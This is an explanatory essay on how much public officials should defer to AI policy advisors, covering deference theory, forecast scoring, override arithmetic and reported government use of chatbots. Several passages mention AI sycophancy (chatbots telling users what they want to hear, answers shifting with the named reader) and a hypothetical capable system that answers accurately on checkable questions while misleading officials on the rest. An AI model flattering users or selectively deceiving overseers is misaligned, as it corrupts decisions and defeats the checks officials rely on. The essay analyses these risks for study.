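# How much public decision-makers should defer to AI policy advisors

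## What deferring to an AI advisor means and how governments use such advice

An AI policy advisor is an AI system that gives a public official forecasts, analysis or recommendations on a decision, while the official keeps the formal power to decide. Some are statistical models that rate one person's file at a time, and others are chatbots that can compare tax reforms or draft a ministerial brief. Officials in many countries now use the chatbots for ordinary policy work, and researchers disagree about how far officials should follow the answers.

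Suppose a housing minister has to decide whether to cap yearly rent increases in the capital at 3%. Her department recommends the cap and expects it to have little effect on the supply of rented homes. Her AI advisor recommends against it and estimates a 70% chance that supply will fall by more than a tenth within three years. She has read both papers and finds the department's more convincing.

### Consulting, weighing, deferring and delegating

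The minister consults the advisor if she searches its answer for facts and objections she had missed, then decides on her own reasoning. She weighs its advice if she also counts the advisor's conclusion itself as a reason, alongside the department's paper and what she knows of the city. She defers if she drops the cap because the advisor recommended against it, although she would keep it on her own judgment. She delegates if she arranges beforehand for the advisor's output to settle the matter, for instance by ordering officials to apply whatever cap it produces each January.

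Deference means adopting an advisor's judgment because the advisor made it, even where one's own reasoning points elsewhere. If the AI paper's argument had changed the minister's mind about rent caps, she would be acting on that argument, and it would make little difference whether a machine or a professor wrote it. The advisor's reliability matters only when she cannot settle the argument herself. Overriding a recommendation means deciding against it. A minister who merely defers can still do that later, but one who has delegated the decision must first take back the power to make it.

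Philosophers have two accounts of how people should treat the judgment of a better-placed advisor, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defines both for AI. On the pre-emption view, the advisor's judgment replaces the user's own reasons on the question, while on the total-evidence view, the user weighs it together with those reasons. Lange prefers the total-evidence view, but thinks few current AI systems meet the conditions that both accounts presuppose: sustained accuracy in a defined field, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when the system is failing. The closest examples he gives are narrow medical-imaging tools, whose task is very different from advising on rent policy.

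The two accounts can lead to the same decision. A minister who gives the advisor nine-tenths of the weight will nearly always reach the same conclusion it does. She can also defer on only part of the question, accepting the 70% forecast on the advisor's word but still imposing the cap because she values the security of current tenants more than the choice available to future ones.

### Two kinds of advisor

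A statistical scoring tool takes a fixed list of facts about one case and returns a number, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text in answer to almost any question. Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026) explain in *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* that older machine-learning models classify cases or predict outcomes, while generative models learn the patterns of their training data and produce new content that resembles it.

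Much of the evidence on how officials respond to machine advice comes from scores, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies to policy advice from chatbots. An agency uses a score to answer the same question thousands of times and later learns what happened in many of those cases, so anyone with the data can count the errors. Advice on a rent cap for the capital can't be checked this way, because there is only one cap and nobody will observe the same city without it. A score is also the same whenever the file is the same, whereas a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the request. In small-scale tests for AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, naming a different politician as the reader sometimes reversed the answer about which policy the evidence favoured.

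The form of the advice also affects how easily officials can see the judgments in it. A caseworker who sees a risk score of 8 out of 10 knows she has received a score, but a policy brief arrives with its options and terms already chosen. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, warns that an official who drafts with a language model may not notice that the draft favours some political principles over others. The minister then receives a recommendation that hides the trade-offs, and may follow the model's judgment without knowing it.

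A chatbot could also have an advantage over a bare numerical score, because a minister can ask it for its reasons, for the best case against its own recommendation, or for what would change the forecast. Studies of scores cannot settle whether these written reasons help officials catch mistakes or only make the mistakes more persuasive.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An advisor's track record is the set of its past answers that have been scored against known outcomes. There are two standard ways to assess a track record of forecasts.

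Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A minister's advisor that has given 200 events a 70% chance is well calibrated at that level if about 140 of them happened.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that does not as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

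The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1. Perfectly calibrated 70% forecasts average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is not far below 0.25. One striking success or failure is therefore weak evidence of an advisor's skill.

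Calibration alone is a weak reason to rely on a forecaster. Suppose 30 of 100 public housing schemes will finish late. A forecaster who knows only this base rate gives every scheme a 30% chance of delay. These forecasts are exactly calibrated and score 0.21, but they are useless to a minister choosing which schemes to inspect. A second forecaster gives 40 schemes a 60% chance of delay, and 24 of them finish late. The same forecaster gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 6 of them finish late. These forecasts are also exactly calibrated, but they score better, at 0.15, entirely because they distinguish risky schemes from safe ones.

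Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions were. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always answers "2%" scores about 0.02 without any insight. A supplier's low score is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of officials, experts or a simple base rate on the same questions.

In three years the minister can check the forecast about supply, but can't use this arithmetic to grade the advice to drop the rent cap. That advice also depends on how much a sitting tenant's security is worth. Whether to drop the cap is therefore a contested policy question, meaning one on which people disagree about values as well as facts, so no later outcome settles who was right.

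### What officials are known to do

In early 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, surveyed public managers and found that 30% used ChatGPT or something similar at work and another 44% planned to. For a later study for the Centre, Mikalef and colleagues drew on 31 interviews between March and November 2025 in eight administrations, including the city of Copenhagen and the Norwegian welfare agency. Interviewees mostly described using the tools to draft, summarise and search documents and to test ideas. One data scientist admitted becoming "very dependent" on them. The researchers chose people with experience of AI projects, so the interviews cannot show how common such use or dependence is.

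Much of this use is unofficial. Several interviewees found their employer's approved tool weaker than the commercial ones and switched between the two. *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same from interviews with 37 senior public servants in Australia. Some agencies had blocked chatbots on work devices, and some staff then used their own devices. One interviewee used a personal iPad and a ChatGPT subscription they paid for themselves. Officials there asked chatbots for first drafts of policy briefs and for a preliminary sense of an issue's risks and possible solutions. These early answers can determine which options anyone goes on to study.

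*Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) gives the closest view of actual exchanges. It describes thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from city officials in the US state of Washington, which two newsrooms obtained through public records requests. Most of the logs cover routine work such as spreadsheets, meeting notes and the tone of emails, but some contain policy advice. An employee of the city of Everett uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protection and asked which policy questions the city should consider. Another asked about the effects of a zoning proposal in a low-income neighbourhood, and ChatGPT praised the policy as "thoughtfully designed".

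Staff caught several errors, including invented passenger figures for an airport and a state law that does not exist. ChatGPT once summarised 29 public comments on Everett's development plan as expressing worry about rapid growth, but the employee, who had read them, replied that they mostly supported more housing. The city council later approved plan updates containing long passages of ChatGPT text, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version. He also found no disclosure of AI use in the documents he reviewed, although Everett's guidance had called for labels on such material since July 2024.

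These logs document officials consulting AI and drafting with it. They cannot show whether officials deferred to it, because they record the question and the answer but not what the official would have decided alone. They also include only the errors that somebody noticed. US officials came closer to delegation when they ran descriptions of humanities grants through ChatGPT before cancelling many of them.

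Less is known about how ministers use chatbots. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* requested and obtained seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, including one on why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, reports that the British government rejected later requests for wider sets of prompts as "vexatious". When the group sent a request about Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role. But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spent an hour or two a day using one to structure his thoughts. Both statements can be true only if those thoughts fell outside his work as minister, which AlgorithmWatch finds hard to believe.

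Governments have also built their own tools. The Institute for Government describes three from Britain: Redbox, which summarises policy documents; Consult, which groups responses to public consultations; and Parlex, which helps officials plan a bill's passage through parliament. The Institute notes that a minister with a tool like Redbox can ask a language model a question as well as an official. It expects some ministers to become better informed and challenge their departments, and some to grow attached to superficial talking points. Redbox had over 6,000 users in summer 2025, but by October the government was winding it down as departments moved to commercial products.

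Some institutions allow AI for certain tasks and forbid it for others. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the press. Two months earlier, The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEPs propose AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) had covered a draft paper that the Irish politician Barry Andrews wrote with the help of AI. Everett's unlabelled documents and Australia's personal iPads are reasons not to assume that officials follow such rules.

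### The suspected origin of the US tariff formula

The best-known alleged case of a government acting on a chatbot's answer is the "reciprocal" tariff schedule that President Trump announced in April 2025. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explains that the official formula divides the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country. It doesn't measure foreign tariffs or other barriers. The denominator also included two Greek-letter terms, but their values, 4 and 0.25, multiplied to 1 and didn't affect the result. The administration then halved the result and set a minimum of 10%. A country that sold the United States $100 billion of goods and bought $60 billion would get 40 ÷ 100 = 40%, halved to 20%.

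People suspected chatbots of being the source of Trump's tariff formula because they suggest much the same one. Roberts (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, reports that, according to users of the social network X, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all offered a version of the formula when asked for an easy way to even out trade deficits. Reporters at the technology site The Verge repeated the test with similar results.

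Reporting on the decision points to people rather than AI as the source of the tariff formula. According to The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025), aides from several agencies spent weeks preparing options, many of them more sophisticated, and Trump personally chose this formula. The newspaper could not establish who had proposed it, but noted that it resembled a method that Peter Navarro, a trade adviser, published during Trump's first term. *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists senior officials who each credited someone else or denied involvement.

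The chatbot tests are weak evidence of where the formula came from. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to turn a trade gap into a tariff rate, so chatbots' answers would match the formula whether an aide asked a chatbot, adapted Navarro's method or worked it out unaided. None of these accounts includes a prompt, a log or a witness, and AlgorithmWatch calls the link "admittedly unprovable". Even if a chatbot did supply the formula, the president chose it over alternatives that his staff had given him, which is far from deferring to a machine. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, but the ruling did not settle where the formula came from.

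### Three views of what officials should do

There are three views on what someone in the housing minister's position should do. The first is that she should follow whichever advisor has the better record, because mixing in a less accurate judgment makes the result worse. The second is that she should treat the AI's advice as one piece of evidence and weigh it with the rest. The third is that accuracy doesn't give an advisor the right to decide for the public. People who hold these views disagree about how accurate AI advisors are compared with officials and human experts, whether officials can spot bad advice, and what lessons to draw from the long use of human experts. They also disagree about whether advice on contested policy can be neutral, who is responsible for the result, and how anyone could test an advisor before relying on it.

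## The case for following the advisor with the better record

On the pre-emption view, the housing minister should adopt the advisor's 70% forecast if she has good reason to think the advisor is right more often than she is on such questions. She doesn't have to forget the department's paper or think it weak, but it should no longer affect her forecast. Supporters argue that any compromise between her own judgment and the advisor's would make her less accurate.

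### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz devised the argument in the 1980s to explain when people have reason to obey an authority. He used the example of advice on buying and selling shares. Linda Zagzebski later extended the argument from actions to beliefs, and she defends the extension in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014).

Suppose a minister and her advisor answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The advisor gets 80 right and the minister gets 60, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on about 48 questions and both wrong on about 8, so on these 56 it makes no difference whose answer she uses. They disagree on the other 44, where the advisor is right about 32 times and the minister about 12.

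If she always follows the advisor, she gets 80 right. Suppose instead that she gives the advisor's view extra weight but still sides with herself in half of their disagreements. Unless she can tell which half to choose, she gains about 6 right answers and loses about 16, ending with 70. Each disagreement she settles in her own favour lowers her expected score, so she does best by always following the advisor.

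Her own opinion is still informative in this example. The advisor is right in 86% of the cases where the two agree but only 73% of those where they disagree, so she has reason to be less confident in its answer after a disagreement. Even then, the advisor is much more likely to be right than she is.

For Zagzebski, someone is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. She accepts that a machine can meet this standard and gives satellite navigation as an example. But she thinks authority between people also involves a trust that navigation systems lack.

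The philosopher Arnon Keren accepts pre-emption but rejects this argument for it. He points out that an investor must either sell or keep a share, while a believer can also suspend judgment. By doing so in some disagreements, the believer avoids the worst outcome, a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, so the layperson should do so when the expert does. A calculation with probabilities supports her reply. If the advisor's 70% forecasts remain well calibrated even where the minister disagrees, a minister who replaces them with 50% worsens her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25 (lower is better). A minister is also less able than a believer to suspend judgment, because leaving rents uncapped is itself a policy.

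### Simple rules against expert judges

The track-record argument matters only if some advisors are more accurate than the people they advise. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an early reason to think that even very simple advisors can be. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies comparing professional judgment with a statistical rule on outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the professionals.

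Later reviews confirmed the pattern. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of rules, and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. Many of these rules only add up a few facts with fixed weights. One advantage is that they treat identical cases the same way, which a tired or distracted expert may not do.

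A 1984 study by Dana Leli and Susan Filskov comes close to a direct test of pre-emption. They asked clinicians to identify brain dysfunction from the results of intelligence tests. A statistical rule was right in 83% of cases and experienced clinicians in 58%. When the clinicians could also see the rule's answer, they improved to 75%, but they would have done better by copying it.

Meehl also described the classic case for ignoring a formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg, and the formula has no information about that. Meehl and his successors accepted such exceptions but warned that experts see too many of them.

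These studies make it plausible that a machine could outperform an official. But they mostly covered judgments about individual people, so they are not evidence that a chatbot can forecast the effects of a rent cap.

### When an override helps

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has suggested a compromise in which people defer to an authority except when they are certain it is wrong. Whether this improves on full deference depends on how often the authority is in fact wrong when people are certain it is.

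For yes-or-no questions, simple algebra gives the condition. Let the advisor be right with probability *a*. The official overrides a share *h* of the advisor's wrong answers, which helps, and a share *f* of its right answers, which does harm. Her accuracy is then:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The first term covers the right answers she leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong answers she reverses. Without any overrides her accuracy would be *a*. Overriding therefore helps only if (1 − a)h is greater than af, which is the same as:

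h/f > a/(1 − a)

An official who overrides 40% of an advisor's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has an *h*/*f* of 4, so she is clearly better than chance at spotting mistakes. The table shows how she does with advisors of different quality.

| Advisor's accuracy | *h*/*f* needed for overrides to help | Her accuracy with overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | more than 1.5 | 70% |
| 75% | more than 3 | 77.5% |
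| 80% | more than 4 | 80% |
| 90% | more than 9 | 85% |
| 99% | more than 99 | 89.5% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but it helps with the weaker advisors and does harm with the stronger ones. Over 1,000 questions, an advisor with 90% accuracy gives 100 wrong answers and 900 right ones. She corrects 40 of the wrong answers and spoils 90 of the right ones. A better advisor leaves her fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to spoil, so she must be more discerning.

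Equivalently, more than half of her overrides must turn out to be right. This is easier to check, because an office that records its overrides and later learns the correct answers can count how many were right without estimating *h* or *f*.

When there are more than two options, an official can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, so she needs to be more discerning than the formula implies. But overriding can also be more worthwhile than the formula implies, because it treats all errors as equally harmful. If each of the 40 mistakes she catches would have done five times as much harm as each of the 90 she introduces, her overrides are worth making even though they lower her accuracy. An official who overrides only to prevent disasters can therefore do good even if her score is poor.

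### Evidence the advisor has already counted

Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that an official who uses her own knowledge to look for the advisor's mistakes will usually fail, because an expert has normally already considered the layperson's evidence and is better at judging what it shows. If she adds that evidence to the expert's conclusion, she will probably count it twice or give it the wrong weight.

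Suppose the minister has read that landlords are threatening to sell if she imposes a cap, and the advisor already took those reports into account in its 70% forecast. If she raises the figure to 80% because of the reports, she counts them twice. It would be absurd for the advisor to move to 80% on learning that a minister had read the same reports, but it ought to do so if 80% were the better forecast.

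Grundmann's argument applies only when the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence supports several equally rational answers. He thinks people who consult experts typically meet all three conditions.

Ministers may fail to meet these conditions more often. A minister who knows of an unannounced subsidy for new rental housing has evidence like Meehl's broken leg. If secrecy rules allow, her best course is to give it to the advisor and ask for a new forecast. Economists with the same data can also reasonably disagree about rent control. Both problems limit how far she should let the advisor's judgment replace her own, but neither gives her a reason to count the newspaper reports again.

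A well-known objection is that pre-emption leads to blind trust. If a reliable doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient should surely refuse, but pre-emption seems to rule out the reasons for refusing. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann doesn't think Zagzebski can give this answer if the patient's only grounds are medical beliefs that the doctor's judgment has already replaced. He allows the patient to rely on evidence from outside the field, such as other doctors' disagreement.

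He also argues that an answer can seem absurd and still be right. Most people expect that adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator would leave almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but if the rope is spaced evenly, the gap is about 1.9 metres. His view implies that a minister who gets a startling forecast should look for independent grounds for doubt, such as a second advisor who disagrees or an error in the data, before she rejects it. This advice is hard to follow, because an absurd answer is often the first sign of a fault that a busy official will see.

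### Experts who are unsure of themselves

Philosophers usually express deference about probabilities as a rule called Reflection: on learning that the expert's probability is *x*, adopt *x*. In symbols:

P(event | expert's probability is x) = x

Under this rule, a minister who learns that the advisor's forecast is 70% moves to 70%, whether her earlier estimate was 10% or 60%.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why Reflection fails when experts are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose the minister wants to defer to whichever of two AI models is better informed about housing, but doesn't know which one that is. Model A gives an 80% chance that A is better informed, and model B's probabilities are different. If she learns that the better model's probabilities are the ones A gives, she can be certain that A is the better model. But Reflection requires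 her to adopt all of A's probabilities, including the 80% chance that A is better, which contradicts her certainty.

A popular fix is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. This removes the contradiction, but Dorst and colleagues show that the revised rule is too weak. For example, an expert might always give only a 20% chance to whichever of two possibilities is true. Someone who thinks the two equally likely can satisfy the revised rule while knowing that this expert always states a higher probability for the false possibility.

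"Deference Done Better" proposes that you defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. An expert can meet this standard without being certain. Suppose you think two possibilities are equally likely, and the expert will give the first 90% if it is true and the second 80% if it is true. Either way, the expert's probabilities are closer to the truth than yours.

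This standard is stricter than requiring a good Brier score. An advisor that rounded every 2% risk down to zero would worsen its expected Brier score on those forecasts only from 0.0196 to 0.02, but it would be useless to a minister deciding whether to pay for protection against a rare disaster.

The repair also weakens the case for pre-emption. It compares the expert's probabilities with the ones you held before hearing them, and leaves open whether you could do better still by revising yours in light of the expert's. It requires your estimate to be at least *x* when you learn that the expert's is at least *x*, and at most *x* when you learn that the expert's is at most *x*, but it doesn't require you to copy the expert's figure.

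The definition also combines the expert's probabilities with the decision-maker's own values, so the theorem gives the minister no reason to follow a recommendation that depends on a different view of how much tenants' security matters.

### Advisors far more capable than people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to AI systems that greatly exceed human ability in nearly every field. Under his principle of epistemic deference, we should defer to such a system's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics.

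If the premise is true, the override condition makes this conclusion hard to reject. When an advisor is right 99% of the time, an official's overrides can improve accuracy only if the official is more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. People who know far less than the advisor are unlikely to manage that without new evidence.

Bostrom also applied the principle to values. He argued that people may be confused about what they want or what is right, and that a superintelligence could do some of the thinking needed to work it out. This takes the principle well beyond forecasts, to contested questions where there is no track record to rely on.

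The principle concerns the system's best estimates, but an official sees only its written advice. A very capable system that misstated its best estimates would be a poor advisor, and officials could be slow to notice. A scored record of its forecasts would help, and people can compile one even for an advisor more capable than they are, because scoring a forecast only requires waiting for the outcome. But a system could answer accurately on questions that people can check and still mislead them on the rest.

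### A record on questions of the same kind

All of these arguments depend on knowing that the advisor is more accurate on the question at hand. A good record on medical scans or mathematics is weak evidence that an advisor will be accurate about rent caps. Lange rejects pre-emption, partly because users may come to see AI systems as infallible. One of his grounds for withholding deference is that the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.

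It is often unclear which past questions are of the same kind as the current one. The forecast about the minister's rent cap can be grouped with forecasts about rent controls in large cities, about housing supply, or about policy in general. The narrowest group is the most relevant but may contain only a handful of cases, while the widest may contain thousands that have little to do with rents.

A short record also leaves a lot of uncertainty about an advisor's accuracy. Suppose an advisor has answered 40 comparable yes-or-no questions and got 30 right. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. At 60%, overrides help if *h*/*f* is above 1.5, but at 86% the ratio must be above about 6. The official in the table has a ratio of 4, so she could not tell from this record whether her overrides were doing good or harm.

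The minister also needs to know her own accuracy on the same questions, and few officials write down forecasts that anyone could score. She has a strong reason to adopt the advisor's 70% estimate if it has clearly outperformed her department on dozens of past forecasts about city housing markets. But the track-record argument gives her no reason to set her own judgment aside if the supplier can show her only exam results and satisfied customers.

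## The case for treating AI advice as one piece of evidence

On the total-evidence view, the housing minister should revise her own estimate in light of the advisor's 70% forecast, perhaps by a lot, while still weighing what she already knows about the city. Lange calls the output of a proven system a contributory reason. Such output should usually count for far more than an official's hunch.

The basic argument for this view is that even very good advisors lack some relevant facts. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who trained as a pilot. Bocheński had carefully worked out a route that passed one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly a different way at 5,500 feet, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed. Jäger thinks the story suggests that Bocheński had good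 reasons the instructor didn't know about. Obeying may still have been right, since the instructor had far more experience, but the calculations could have been treated as evidence too.

Some critics think it is never right to let an authority's judgment replace one's own reasons. Jäger, a more moderate critic, accepts that it can be right when a layperson is clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

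### Three objections to pre-emption

Lange takes three standard objections to pre-emption and argues that each is stronger when the advisor is an AI system.

One objection to pre-emption, which means setting your own reasons aside in favor of an expert's judgment, is that it leads to uncritical deference. Experts miss things, and a layperson who has set her own reasons aside is badly placed to notice what they missed. People know that human experts miss things, but Lange worries that they will assume an AI system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. A minister may then never mention the fact that would have changed the system's forecast.

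Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption can entrench bad beliefs. Someone who grows up among extremists will choose extremist authorities, and pre-emption then tells him to set aside the doubts that might have changed his mind. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities if an authority must really be better placed to know, but he admits that this doesn't help people choose. Lange thinks the problem is harder to notice with AI, because AI systems also shape what people read and show none of the hesitation that might put a user on guard. A ministry could run into this problem if it used one model to summarise the research, draft the department's paper and answer the minister's questions about that paper. The minister would then learn very little from agreement between the department and the advisor.

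Lange's remaining objection is that people lose their own grounds for belief and gain no new ones. A doctor who adopts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan produced it has stopped relying on medical reasoning, with nothing to replace it. If an auditor later finds a fault in the system, the doctor has to start again.

This last objection applies less to chatbots than to scoring tools, because chatbots give reasons when asked. But those reasons may make uncritical deference worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that showing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, encourages people to see the model as a superior source and defer to it.

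Supporters of pre-emption can accept much of this. Zagzebski says that replacing one's reasons does not require ignoring them, so the minister can keep the department's paper on file and return to it if the advisor fails. Pre-emption also doesn't require anyone to trust a system more than its record warrants. The objections are more convincing as predictions about habits. Lange predicts that specialists who always defer will lose the skill to notice when a system goes wrong, while those who keep looking for reasons not to defer will retain it. Both predictions are plausible, but his paper doesn't test them.

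### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange turns the view into a rule. The user withholds or reconsiders deference if any of four conditions holds, and otherwise defers. The minister can apply all four to the advisor's forecast about her rent cap.

**The question lies outside the validated domain.** If the supplier tested the advisor only on national house prices, the minister has no evidence of its accuracy on rental supply under a rent cap. A recommendation to drop the cap lies outside any validated domain, because whether to drop it is a contested policy question.

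**There are signs of bias or recurring error.** Suppose officials find 40 earlier cases in which the advisor gave a 70% chance of a fall in supply, and supply fell in only 20 of them. The advisor seems to exaggerate this risk. A minister can still use its latest 70% forecast by treating it as closer to 50%.

**A comparably reliable authority disagrees.** The department expects the cap to have little effect on supply, but its disagreement meets this condition only if its forecasters are about as accurate as the advisor. The minister can't tell unless someone has scored their forecasts. A second chatbot may not help much either, because two models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

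**The official has evidence that the system probably lacked.** Suppose the city's two largest landlords have privately promised the minister that they will keep renting out their flats if rents are capped. Lange would let her tell the system about the promise and ask for a new forecast, or weigh the promise herself. If she asks again, the system may tell her what she wants to hear, as chatbots tend to do. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, lists this tendency among the features that affect when people are justified in relying on such systems. The minister should describe the promise without revealing which answer she hopes for. If the promise is too confidential to share with the system, she has to weigh it herself.

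### Combining two forecasts

How much the minister should change her estimate depends mostly on whether the advisor has already used her evidence. Suppose supply has fallen this much after about half of similar caps, so the base rate is 50%. The minister lowers her estimate to 30% based on her own evidence, and the advisor raises its estimate to 70% based on its evidence.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 70% chance is odds of 7/3, a 30% chance is 3/7, and a 50% chance is 1. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the rule is:

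combined odds = (official's odds × advisor's odds) ÷ base-rate odds

Independent here means that, once the outcome is fixed, knowing what one of them has seen doesn't help predict what the other has seen. In the minister's case, the rule gives odds of (3/7 × 7/3) ÷ 1 = 1, or a 50% chance. Her evidence and the advisor's are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so they cancel out.

If the advisor already had her evidence, this calculation counts it twice. The advisor's other evidence must have pointed to about 84%, and hers brought the forecast down to 70%. Since that forecast already combines both, she should move all the way to 70%.

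| Base rate | Minister | Advisor | Evidence | Where the minister should end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 70% | Independent | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 70% | Advisor already used hers | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | Independent | 84% |
| 20% | 30% | 70% | Independent | 80% |

The last two rows show why splitting the difference is a poor general rule. When two people reach 70% on separate evidence, together they have more reason for confidence than either has alone. If the base rate is 20%, even the minister's 30% counts as evidence that supply will fall, because what she knows raised the chance from 20% to 30%.

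Jäger doubts that anyone can make the charge of double counting precise. He argues that "an authority believes this partly because of my evidence" is a different reason from the evidence itself, so a layperson may use both. He also reports the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's word plus a further reason supports a belief better than the authority's word alone, provided the two are logically independent and neither makes the other less likely. The arithmetic counts against both arguments, because two reasons can be different and logically independent and still overlap in what they show. If the advisor has already given the minister's evidence its proper weight, that evidence gives her no reason to adjust the forecast.

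She will often be unsure what evidence the advisor used. If, after seeing both figures, she thinks the advisor is as likely as not to have had her evidence, she should settle on 60%, halfway between the two answers. The rule also assumes that both forecasts are well calibrated. If her 30% is a guess with no track record behind it, she should stay close to 70%.

Most of what a minister knows about rents comes from department papers, published research and the news, and a capable advisor will often have used the same material. Her best reason for settling on a figure well below the advisor's is information the advisor didn't have.

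### How far the view differs from pre-emption

When none of Lange's conditions holds, the minister adopts the 70% under both his rule and pre-emption. The two also lead to the same result in most cases where a condition does hold. The track-record argument doesn't support deferring outside the validated domain or to a system with known faults, and Grundmann also lets laypeople take other experts' disagreement into account.

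The remaining question is how to treat evidence the advisor lacked. Jan Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson who looks up on a clear night and can't see it. They let the layperson weigh what she saw because the question is no longer in the field where the astronomer knows better. Jäger objects that a layperson who did see the comet would be using the same method, so the astronomer would lose her authority because her prediction came true. His objection is a good one, but it concerns how to describe the case, and both sides let the layperson count what she sees as evidence.

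In practice, the difference depends on how readily officials conclude that a condition holds. On rent control, a minister can usually find a respectable economist who disagrees with the advisor. She can also nearly always think of something the system might not have considered, and Lange requires only that this be plausible. A minister who dislikes a forecast could use the rule to ignore it every time. The override condition implies that this would usually lower her accuracy if the advisor is good. Lange sets no threshold for any of his conditions. An office that records its overrides could also note the condition behind each one, to learn which conditions are worth acting on.

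Following the rule also takes time. Zagzebski says deference is often just a "strategy for intellectual economy", and a minister with forty decisions a week has good reason to save effort. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, treat policymakers' attention as a scarce resource, and checking four conditions for every forecast would use up a lot of it. A department could divide the work by having analysts establish once, for each system, what it has been good at and where it tends to err. The minister would then only have to ask who disagrees with this forecast and what information she has that the system lacks.

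### Whether AI can be an authority at all

Lange assumes that an AI system can be an authority on what to believe, but several philosophers deny this. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. They deny that people have a duty to rely on a system just because it is very accurate. In their account, the expert can be a hybrid of a person and a system that person has learned to use well. The minister would then trust an analyst working with the model, and would have less reason to trust the same forecast if she had asked the model herself.

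Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the argument that people should trust opaque AI systems in the same way that they already trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. Boisseau denies that experts and AI systems are similar black boxes that deserve the same blind trust. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was never meant to show that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust. They add that something may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. One reason the line between the two is hard to draw, given by Žliobaitė (2026) in *AI in Science*, is that instruments that learn now make inferences that scientists used to make themselves.

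Part of the dispute is about definitions. Jäger requires an authority to be substantially better placed than the layperson, so an advisor who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The philosopher Rico Hauswald has proposed a definition that would include AI, which Bell summarizes as anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should believe accordingly. Bell objects that this would make tree rings authorities on the age of trees. He recommends setting the definitions aside and asking what people should do if the AI were a human informant, unless the two differ in a way that matters to the question.

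If an AI advisor has forecast city housing well, the minister has a reason to use its next forecast, whether she calls it an expert or a gauge. Similarly, counting a tree's rings is a better way to tell its age than guessing, even though the tree doesn't understand its age.

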